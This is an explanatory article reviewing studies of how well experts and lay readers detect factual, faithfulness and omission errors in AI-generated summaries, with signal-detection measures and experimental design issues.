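# Can Domain Experts Detect Errors in AI-Generated Summaries?

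## What counts as an error and who counts as an expert

People use large language models to summarize research papers, medical notes, legal testimony and sales data. The summaries read smoothly whether or not they are right, so the usual safeguard is to have someone who knows the subject read them before anyone acts on them. Researchers in medicine and human–computer interaction have tested how often these readers notice errors. Their results depend heavily on what they count as an error and whom they count as an expert.

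### One passage, one faulty summary

Take an invented passage from a report on amlodipine, a common medicine for high blood pressure:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults. After twelve weeks, systolic blood pressure had fallen by 11 mmHg in the amlodipine group and by 4 mmHg in the placebo group. Nineteen people taking amlodipine left the trial because of swollen ankles, as did two people taking placebo.

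And a summary, also invented, of the kind a language model might write:

> In a twelve-week trial of 240 adults, amlodipine lowered systolic blood pressure by 11 mmHg, compared with 7 mmHg for placebo. The drug works by relaxing the walls of the blood vessels.

The placebo figure in the summary contradicts the passage, which gives 4 mmHg. A cardiologist would find either number plausible and so would need the passage to detect the error. Even a reader with no medical training could detect it by comparing the two texts.

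The sentence about blood vessels is an unsupported addition, though it is true. A reader can see that it is new by comparing the texts, but needs outside knowledge to tell whether it is true.

Leaving out the swollen ankles is an error of omission, so there are no wrong words for a reader to notice. To catch it, a reader must either read the passage looking for what is missing or know amlodipine well enough to expect ankle swelling, one of its best-known side effects, to be mentioned.

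A *faithfulness error* is a statement in a summary that its source text contradicts or does not support, so the placebo figure and the sentence about blood vessels are both faithfulness errors. A *factual error* is a statement that is false, whatever the source says. An *omission* is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. A statement can contain a faithfulness error without a factual error, or the reverse. If the passage had wrongly called amlodipine a beta blocker and the summary had repeated it, the summary would be faithful but factually wrong, and even a careful comparison of the two texts would not reveal the error.

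Much of the literature uses a looser word, "hallucination", whose definition varies between papers. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, apply it to any information absent from the input, which would include the true sentence about blood vessels. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reserves "genuine hallucination" for claims that no credible source can verify, which would exclude that sentence. The choice of definition affects comparisons between people and models. On SciNews, one of the datasets in the 2026 paper, human-written summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside knowledge also counted. The paper attributes this to people more often adding background on purpose, while models more often make it up.

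Omissions bring a different difficulty, because someone has to decide what was important. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected ten physicians' comments on summaries of patient records by the March 2023 version of GPT-4. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although a note in its input mentioned it. Another swapped "severe" and "moderate" in describing a narrowed heart valve. The physicians' written comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and only 5 about hallucinated or erroneous content. These counts cover only the errors the physicians noticed, and Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also note that emergency and primary-care physicians look for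 different things in a record, so doctors can disagree about whether leaving something out is an error.

### Error types in an academic search engine

Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined real errors more closely in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*. They had two models summarize the top five results for each of ten queries, such as "psychosocial stress", in a search engine for social-science publications and datasets. The models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, were both well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The researchers instructed them to mention every result, rely only on the records supplied and avoid interpretation. Three of the researchers then compared each summary with the titles, abstracts and keywords behind it and settled their disagreements by discussion. They labelled five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries correct, four partially correct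 and one incorrect. They labelled two of Llama 4 Scout's summaries correct and eight partially correct.

The researchers commented on six types of error in the faulty summaries. The last column of the table below adds what a reader would need to catch each type.

| Type of error | Model and count | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or unsupported description | GPT-4o mini 3, Llama 4 Scout 3 | "Marriage transfers", where the record has only "marriage" | The record |
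| Speculation | GPT-4o mini 3 | A result "may provide contextual insights" | The record |
| Omitted search result | GPT-4o mini 2 | No mention of an item on social security and fairness | The list of results |
| Wrong or invented study number | Llama 4 Scout 4 | A citation of "ZA7730" for a different study | The record or the database |
| Illogical grouping | Llama 4 Scout 2 | Unrelated studies lumped together | Knowledge of the studies |
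| Formatting and language | Llama 4 Scout 2 | A needless list of topics at the end | Attention |

Ten queries are too few to estimate how common each type of error is. But detecting most of the types would require checking the source, even for an expert. A sociologist, for example, would not recognize a wrong study number from subject knowledge alone. One commenter attributed the speculation to the prompt, which had pushed the model to relate each result to the user's query.

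Schott and colleagues then had 30 social scientists and social-science students search with and without GPT-4o mini's summaries. Half of them preferred the version with summaries, and the 25 who rated reliability gave it an average of 4.8 out of 7. Participants rarely expanded a summary beyond the four lines displayed. The experiment measured workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence, but did not test whether anyone noticed an error.

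### How often AI summaries go wrong

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summarization, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread must come from differences in what each team counted as a hallucination.

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had a language model turn 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations into clinical notes under 18 different set-ups, producing 450 notes. Two clinicians checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. They marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences as having no basis in the transcript (1.47%), and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as relevant but missing from the note (3.45%). These percentages make the two problems look closer in size than they are because their denominators differ. On average, each note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences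 and 3.8 omissions. However, the clinicians judged that 44% of the unsupported sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions.

Later models still have this problem. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (November 2025 versions) the early notes on 256 patients with acute poisoning. The models had to write the record that a senior physician produces after the first ward round, which includes diagnosis and prognosis as well as summary. Three senior emergency physicians judged the records without knowing their origin. They counted 2.31 errors per record for GPT-5.1, 2.56 for DeepSeek and 1.38 for the hospital's own physicians. Most of the difference was in omissions (1.45 per record for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek, against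 0.68 for the physicians), while fabricated content was about equally common in all three groups. Yet the same judges gave DeepSeek's records the highest overall quality score, 24.14 out of 25, against 23.86 for the physicians' records. Even a specialist's high opinion of a text is therefore poor evidence that it has few errors.

The public also encounters such errors. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. In that analysis, one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources.

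Error rates of this size would be tolerable in many settings if readers caught the errors, and institutions are relying on them to do so. Zhu and colleagues call for mandatory physician review before any such record enters a patient's file. Kahl and colleagues note that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. In law, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in the technology and focuses on helping people find them. The amount of text to check is growing. Fortune (2026) cites an American Medical Association report finding that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally to summarize research and prepare clinical documentation, more than double the share in 2023.

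A faulty summary can also distort the reader's memory of the source. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, describes an experiment in which people watched a video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. According to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary answered correctly about the video, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The experiment tested memory of a video, so it doesn't measure how well people check text with the source open. But it suggests a risk for doctors who check a summary from memory of the patient without reopening the notes.

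### Subject, method and machine

People who check summaries are usually chosen for their profession. A *domain expert* here is someone with professional knowledge of the text's subject. The cardiologist who expects the summary to mention swollen ankles is using that knowledge.

Training in method is different from knowledge of the subject. Suppose the summary had claimed that amlodipine works better in women because blood pressure fell significantly among women and not among men. The claim does not follow, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish a difference between the groups. Knowing about hearts and arteries will not help a reader see this. Checking an AI-written data analysis may also require the ability to read code or charts. Visualization literacy is the ability to read and interpret charts and other visual displays of data,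 and researchers measure it with standard tests. A sales manager who knows every product in a bar chart may still overlook that its vertical axis starts at 90 instead of zero.

Knowing how language models fail also helps a reader know where to look. This differs from experience with human colleagues, as the errors listed by Zhu and colleagues show. Physicians had copied "pleural effusion" as "pericardial effusion" and confused milligrams with grams. The models had left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations, and GPT-5.1 had placed a correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of at the top. A senior doctor who has spent years correcting junior staff has had much more practice catching miscopied words and wrong units than noticing that a fluent record lacks the abdominal findings.

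People acquire these kinds of knowledge in different places, so an expert in the subject can be a novice in the rest. Medical training lasts years but may include only one course in statistics, and most doctors now in practice finished it before language models were in use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a gap between the sophistication of AI systems and the competence of the people who use them, and notes that the output is often indistinguishable from an expert's writing. General familiarity with computers does not close the gap. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites research in which even digitally literate users often relied on surface cues. A *non-specialist user* is someone without formal training in the skill that checking requires, whether data analysis, visualization or language models, so the cardiologist with a regression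 table is both a domain expert and a non-specialist user.

### Finding an error and recognizing a machine

Recognizing AI-written text is a different task from finding errors, though people sometimes treat skill at the first as skill at the second. A model can write a summary with no errors, and the physicians in the poisoning study made more than one error per record without AI.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested how well readers who should be good at recognizing authorship could do it. The 69 participants had backgrounds in machine learning, statistics or computer science, and 71% reported good or in-depth knowledge of language models. They read abstracts of machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), and a new one the same model wrote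 from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half of the participants which version they were reading. The other 33 had to guess the version, and made 98 guesses in total.

They got 35 right, about what chance would give with three options. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written in full, they recognized 3 and attributed 20 to a human author. They were moderately confident throughout. One participant praised an abstract written by Llama as the work of "a well educated researcher". Another complained that a human-written abstract gave no results and concluded that it felt machine-made. The second participant noticed an apparent omission, as a checker should, but drew the wrong conclusion about who had written the abstract.

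Akpinar and colleagues describe the guessing participants as "authenticity detectives", who searched the prose for telltale phrasing. Participants who knew the authorship behaved more like "quality assessors" and asked for numbers and evidence. If this holds generally, suspicion about the author could draw attention away from the content. The evidence is fairly weak, since it rests on written comments that a language model sorted into themes under human supervision. The researchers also did not ask anyone to find errors, so the chance-level result does not show how many errors these readers would have caught. To measure that, experimenters need texts whose errors they already know, so they can calculate a reader's hit rate (the share of faulty texts the reader flags) and sensitivity, or d′ (how well the reader tells faulty texts from sound ones).

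## How text-comparison experiments measure error detection

An experiment on error detection needs a task for the reader and a way to score the answers. In a *text-comparison experiment*, people judge a text against its source, or judge two or more texts against each other. Researchers have used five main tasks, which measure rather different things. The invented amlodipine summary, which gives a wrong placebo figure and omits ankle swelling, can illustrate all five.

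### Five tasks for a reader

The simplest task is to rate a summary's accuracy, say from 1 to 7. Ratings are quick to collect and capture the impression a text makes. But a cardiologist who gives the amlodipine summary a 5 may have noticed the wrong figure and thought it minor, or may have missed it and deducted two points for dull prose. An average rating is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The average reliability rating in Schott and colleagues' experiment, for instance, doesn't indicate whether the participants would have rated a faulty summary lower. To measure detection with ratings, experimenters must collect them for both faulty and sound texts and compare the two.

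In a source check, the reader receives the original passage along with the summary and decides whether the summary is faithful to it. This probably overstates how well people detect errors in their usual work if they normally rely on memory or have to search forty pages of notes. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show why the reader chose it. Someone who rejects the summary because she misread the number of adults in the trial gets the same credit as someone who noticed that the placebo figure was wrong.

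Choosing the better of two texts is faster, and AI developers use such choices to train and rank their models. But these choices show only which text a reader prefers. A reader who picks a summary with a wrong figure may have missed the error, or may have seen it and still preferred that summary because it was fuller. If both summaries are wrong, the reader must still pick one unless the experimenter allows a tie or a rejection of both.

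Asking readers to mark the faulty words, such as "7 mmHg", leaves less room for lucky guesses because they have to locate the error. Marking takes longer, and the experimenter needs a rule for partial matches, such as when a reader highlights the whole sentence. Readers can't highlight an omission, so the experimenter has to ask separately what is missing.

The task closest to real work is editing a draft before it goes out, as physicians do with AI-drafted replies to patients. The experimenter can then see whether the error reaches the recipient, which is what ultimately matters. But edits don't show why they were made. A doctor might delete the placebo sentence to save space without noticing the mistake, or notice it and decide it isn't worth fixing. False alarms are also hard to count, because a change to a correct sentence may be a matter of taste.

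### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a reader checks 40 summaries against their sources and says whether each one is faulty. Twenty contain an error and twenty do not. Flagging a faulty summary is a hit, accepting a faulty summary is a miss, and flagging a sound summary is a false alarm. In the formulas below, H is the hit rate, the share of faulty summaries that the reader flags, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound summaries that the reader flags.

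The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since a reader who flags everything scores 100%. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, separates skill from readiness to flag something as an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory assumes that every text arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Faulty texts arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and overlap, so that sound and faulty texts form two bell curves of equal width. The reader flags a text when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*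 (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, about 84% gives 1, and about 16% gives −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader flags faulty and sound texts equally often. A positive c means that the reader tends to accept texts, and a negative c means that the reader tends to flag them.

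Suppose the reader in the example flags 12 of the faulty summaries and 5 of the sound ones. The experimenter then warns the reader that AI summaries often contain mistakes and provides 40 new summaries, half of which are again faulty.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
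| z(F) | −0.674 | −0.126 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Response bias, c | 0.21 | −0.36 |

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rose by 20 percentage points, and d′ hardly changed. The reader had become more suspicious of every summary without getting better at distinguishing summaries with errors from accurate ones. If the study had reported only hits, the warning would have looked like a success. The warning could still be worth giving if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the same reasoning to diagnose errors by language models. A rise in both hits and false alarms suggests a change in bias, while a rise in false alarms with a fall in hits suggests a loss of sensitivity.

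With 20 summaries of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around the reader's first d′ runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.7, so experimenters need many readers or many texts for a precise estimate. They also need to correct perfect scores, because the z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. With that correction, a flawless reader of 4 faulty and 4 sound texts gets a d′ of 2.56, while a flawless reader of 20 and 20 gets 3.96. High values of d′ from experiments of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

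### How often a flag is right

A professional who flags a summary also wants to know how likely it is to contain an error. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, measures this and depends heavily on how common errors are.

Before the warning, the same reader has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If this reader checks 1,000 summaries and half are faulty, the reader flags 300 of the 500 faulty ones and 125 of the 500 sound ones, so 71% of the flags are right. If only 5% are faulty, the reader flags 30 of the 50 faulty summaries and about 238 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 11% of the flags are right, although the reader's skill is the same. After the warning, about 9% of the flags would be right in this second case.

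Experimenters tend to use many faulty texts because they need enough of them to estimate a hit rate. Errors might be much rarer at work. If 5% of summaries there were faulty, a doctor who performed just as well as in the experiment would find that almost nine in ten of her flags were false alarms, and she might reasonably start to flag less. Even so, under 3% of the summaries she accepted would be faulty.

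### Who decides what the errors are

All these calculations require knowing which summaries contain errors. Experimenters score readers' answers against a list of errors called the *ground truth*. If people compile that list by reading, they can miss errors too.

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, examined how much the list depends on the way people make it. They took 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had GPT and Claude models of the time write three summaries of each, 96 in all. They first asked four workers from each of two hiring platforms whether each summary was consistent with its story. The group from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries and the group from Upwork passed 64%. The researchers themselves passed 55%, according to the paper's tables. (The paper's text gives 45%, which matches the share they rejected.)

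The researchers then compared three procedures. In the first, three Upwork workers judged every sentence of every summary, and a summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements to settle on a label. Before the discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the labels. In the third, three new Upwork workers judged whole summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible inconsistencies. Finally, the researchers merged the results into a list of 60 faulty summaries.

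| Procedure | Summaries rejected | On the merged list | Not on the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers judging each sentence | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros result from the merging rule. Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error from the first two procedures but reviewed those from the third, where GPT-4 had sometimes convinced workers of errors that did not exist.

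No procedure came close to finding every faulty summary. Two turned up only in the sentence-by-sentence check, four only in the researchers' own reading and six only with GPT-4's suggestions. One of those six contained the kind of error that is obvious once someone points it out. The summary had a man both reject and insult the heroine, but in the story the insult comes from his husband.

The workers who judged each sentence agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but they missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. Researchers commonly take a score like that as evidence that their labels are sound, but workers can also agree because they all overlooked the same error.

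An incomplete list of errors also lowers good readers' scores. If the sentence-by-sentence labels had been the ground truth, the researchers would have scored 24 hits out of 35 and 19 false alarms out of 61, a d′ of about 0.98, which is hardly better than the reader in the worked example. But Subbiah and colleagues are confident that all 19 "false alarms" were real errors.

The same problem distorts comparisons between people and software. FABLES, an automatic method, splits a summary into claims and uses GPT-4 to check each one. Measured against the sentence-by-sentence labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 67%. The researchers reached 69%, so the software looked about as accurate. Against the merged list, FABLES scored 65% and the researchers 86%. Some of the researchers' gain is circular, since their own labels had gone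 into the merged list.

Marking individual words is harder still to score. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a scheme in which crowd workers highlight problems in a paragraph and assign each to one of ten types. Workers first had to pass a paid training course. Ten of them marked each of about 1,300 news paragraphs, most of which were written by GPT-3 or older models. There was no list of planted errors, so the researchers scored each worker against the combined marks of the other nine. Precision here is the share of a worker's marked words that at least one other worker marked for the same type of problem. Recall is the share of the others' marked words that this worker also marked, so it corresponds to the hit rate.

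For needless repetition, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.35. For mistakes in arithmetic, the figures were 0.72 and 0.14. Both were lowest for the types that depend most on knowledge, at 0.22 and 0.03 for statements that contradict encyclopedic facts and 0.17 and 0.02 for violations of common sense. Dou and colleagues describe a single worker as a judge with high precision and low recall. Recall was low for every type, but precision was not high for the last two.

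A recall of 0.02 does not mean that readers miss 98% of errors, because the combined marks of nine people include mistakes and personal preferences. Two workers who notice the same problem can also highlight different words or choose different labels. Low precision is also ambiguous, since a mark that nobody else made could be a false alarm or a real error that only one person caught.

The researchers hired ten workers per paragraph because individual workers had low recall. If each worker had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of the ten would find it 97% of the time, but a majority would find it only about 5% of the time. Majority voting, a common way to combine labels, can therefore discard most of the real errors that people found.

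### Why preference is not detection

Asking people which of two texts is better doesn't require a list of errors. But their answers depend on everything they like about a text, not just its accuracy.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested error detection with errors they had planted. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions each, which varied in length, language mistakes and factual errors, and corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. They then had 377 crowd workers judge 5,280 pairs of answers and converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, with ties counting as half a win.

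Among the crowd workers, full-length correct answers rated highest, at 1091. Full-length answers with several major factual errors scored 1025, ahead of correct answers of half the length at 970. These ratings imply that the crowd would favour the seriously wrong long answer over the correct short one about 58% of the time.

A group of 20 "experts" did better, rating the long answers with major errors at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029. But they rated long answers with one minor error at 1137, well above the short correct ones. They may have missed the minor errors or decided that the extra detail outweighed an invented name, and their preferences don't show which. "Expert" here means someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so the study provides little evidence about domain experts. The group also judged only 200 pairs, so its ratings are fairly rough.

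Wu and Aji also asked crowd workers to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The workers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). So in their overall preferences, they were not simply noticing the errors and giving more weight to other qualities.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another group check the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality scores the most. Factual and faithfulness errors lowered them much less, even though one of the three tasks was summarizing news articles.

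The researchers then instructed the models to write more or less assertively. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in 4.3% of the outputs written without such an instruction. The researchers carefully checked a subset and found errors in 20.3%. For the most assertive outputs, the crowd workers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The share of errors that the crowd workers caught is unknown, because the percentages do not show whether the two groups marked the same outputs. The researchers' own reading also served as the ground truth. Still, the gap was large, and it widened when the text sounded more confident. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68.

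Later experiments with newer models have found much the same, with some exceptions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers by GPT-4o mini and inserted factual errors by hand into one answer in each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie. They chose the answer without the inserted errors in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs.

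Citations can sway readers who don't check them. In *Search Arena* (2025), a large collection of users' choices between AI answers with web sources, irrelevant citations attracted users almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred correctly attributed citations, and answer length influenced them less (0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can see that kind of mismatch in the answer itself, but they usually have to open a source to notice that it contradicts a claim.

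Preferences carry some information about quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators chose the better of two texts 66.9% of the time. A choice took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 minutes for scoring with a detailed rubric. But under one assumption about how length affects choices, about two-thirds of the margin above chance was associated with length. Using language models as judges does not remove the problem, since *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that models judging research ideas also respond to writing style.

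Experimenters can repair the design by asking instead which of two texts contains the error. They can then calculate sensitivity (d′) directly from the share of right answers, as √2 times the z-score of that share. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to measure how well language models tell AI-written from human-written text. By contrast, the annotation rules in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) allow annotators to reject both answers. Under these rules, fabricated references or statistics will usually outweigh an answer's other merits.

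### Planted errors, warnings and small samples

Planting errors solves much of the ground-truth problem, because the experimenter knows where each error is and can show other readers the same text without it. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves. An attempt to plant an error can also fail. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash corrupt good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and checked 96 of the results by hand. In answers to technical and reasoning questions, 92.2% of the corruptions made the answer invalid, but in creative writing only 59.4% did. Without such a check, a reader who rightly accepted an undamaged text would be counted as missing an error. The original text may also contain errors, and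 a reader who found one would be counted as raising a false alarm.

Natural errors are the ones readers face, but someone has to find them before an experiment can use them. The hardest ones to spot are missed at this stage, so measured hit rates are too high. *STORYSUMM* suggests that this problem may get worse as models improve. Of the nine faulty GPT-4 summaries that the sentence-by-sentence workers identified, only two were caught by all three workers. For ChatGPT, an older model, all three caught four of five. These numbers are small, and not all the other models in the study followed the pattern.

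Experimenters also have to decide what to tell participants. Telling them that some texts contain errors measures what they can find when they are looking, while saying nothing is closer to normal working conditions. The questions themselves can also alert participants to errors. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores followed specific errors more closely when people had just checked the output for those errors than when they had only rated quality. *Represented but misread* told its language-model judges that between 20% and 80% of the texts were AI-written, on the theory that varying this share should shift bias but not sensitivity. Human participants who hear that half the summaries are wrong may also start opening the sources, which would raise their sensitivity as well.

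Finally, the number of judgments can overstate the size of an experiment. Suppose 20 readers each judge the same four faulty summaries and catch half of the errors. If the 80 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 39% to 61%. But if every reader caught the same two errors and missed the other two, the experiment would show only that two errors were easy and two were hard, and adding more readers would not change that. Treating the four errors as the sample gives an interval from about 7% to 93%.

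Real data usually fall somewhere in between. If judgments of the same summary have a correlation of 0.3, the 80 judgments carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and even less if some readers are consistently better at finding errors. The analysis therefore has to allow for differences between texts as well as between people. *JudgmentBench* recalculated its main result of 66.9% without each annotator in turn, and it stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. This is good evidence that no single annotator drove the result, but it does not test whether a few texts did. *Represented but misread* calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related texts, which addresses the dependence between texts. However it is analysed, an experiment with only four faulty summaries can show very little about errors in general, so experimenters need more texts as well as more readers.

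## General readers rating answers with planted false statements

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Seoul National University used planted errors to test how well the public detects false statements by AI. In three experiments, participants read a question and an AI-written answer and rated the answer's accuracy. They had no source text, so their task was to find factual errors. They had to judge mostly from what they already knew, unless the researchers provided search results. Each experiment used dozens of questions and hundreds of readers, so the results don't depend on a handful of easy or hard errors.

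### Correct, slightly false and grossly false answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite people and models to repeat common misconceptions. The researchers skipped polarizing or obscure topics, such as politics, religion and trivia. They had the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, write a correct answer to each question, and they checked these answers by hand. Then they told the model it was playing a game that it would win by showing it could make things up. It wrote two false versions of each answer, a "minor" one with subtle fabrications and a "major" one with obvious ones.

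One question was how Napoleon's height compared with the average man's in his time. The correct answer gave his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The version with a minor error made him 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than average, and the version with a major error made him 7 feet 2 inches.

The 419 participants were American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each rated 18 answers to different questions, six of each kind, from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). For 212 of them, every answer came with a warning similar to the one ChatGPT displayed at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no warning.

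| | Correct answers | Minor false answers | Major false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Mean rating, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Judged inaccurate, no warning | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Judged inaccurate, warning | 8% | 32% | 57% |
| Unsure, no warning | 19% | 25% | 24% |
| Unsure, warning | 20% | 22% | 20% |

Without a warning, participants judged half of the minor false answers and 27% of the major ones to be accurate. Nahar and colleagues describe this as detection at or below chance. But participants rejected 25% of the minor false answers and only 9% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.70 and a response bias (c) of about 1.0. So readers were somewhat able to detect even minor errors, but they were strongly inclined to accept the answers.

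### What the warning changed

The warning slightly improved participants' ability to tell false answers from correct ones, rather than making them more suspicious of every answer. Ratings fell by 0.16 points for minor false answers and 0.26 points for major ones, while ratings of correct answers hardly changed. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = .008). Calculated from the shares in the table, d′ rose from about 0.70 to 0.93 for minor errors and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. Counting "unsure" as a flag gives smaller gains, from 0.60 to 0.69 for minor errors and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones. These d′ values are approximate because they pool all participants' responses.

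With the warning, the share of major false answers that participants judged inaccurate rose by 9 percentage points. There are at least two possible explanations. The warning may have prompted people to compare each answer more carefully with what they knew, or it may have made them more willing to express doubts they already had. About half of the rise matched a fall in "unsure" judgments, which fits the second explanation. The other half matched a fall in "accurate" judgments, which fits either. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants were relatively educated and comfortable with technology, so the warning might help other people less.

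The warning's benefit was small. Participants who saw it still judged 46% of the minor false answers to be accurate. Before rating each answer, participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share it. The warning raised the share of answers they disliked from 27% to 31%, but had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Participants who saw the warning still liked about half of the minor false answers.

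Some evidence also suggests that disclaimers have no effect or backfire. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce trust or perceived correctness. Some participants took them as a sign of honesty, and one said that the disclaimer increased confidence in the information by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. When participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, the average was 3.11 among those who saw it in a banner at the top and 3.12 among those who saw no disclaimer. The paper suggests that people who are used to AI interfaces stop noticing such banners. But the question may be a poor measure of influence, since people who saw no disclaimer gave nearly the same ratings.

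The 2024 experiment is more informative about detection because it compared ratings of correct and false answers. But it lasted about 16 minutes, so it cannot show whether the effect persists after people have seen the same line of text for months.

### Adding search results

Unlike a warning, a web search gives readers evidence about the particular answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* with 560 American participants from Prolific. They again used 54 TruthfulQA questions, but with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all models from 2023 or 2024. Each participant rated nine answers, three of each kind.

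A control group of 191 saw only the questions and answers. Another 192 also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 had to run a search themselves. The search bar already contained a query, which participants could change before opening the results in a new tab and uploading a screenshot.

| Mean accuracy rating | Correct | Minor false | Major false |
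|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search significantly lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of correct ones. The rating gap between correct and minor false answers grew from 0.32 points in the control group to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with the participants' own searches. In the 2024 experiment, the warning had widened the same gap from 0.69 to 0.87. Search appears to have helped more than the warning, though the two experiments used different answers and participants.

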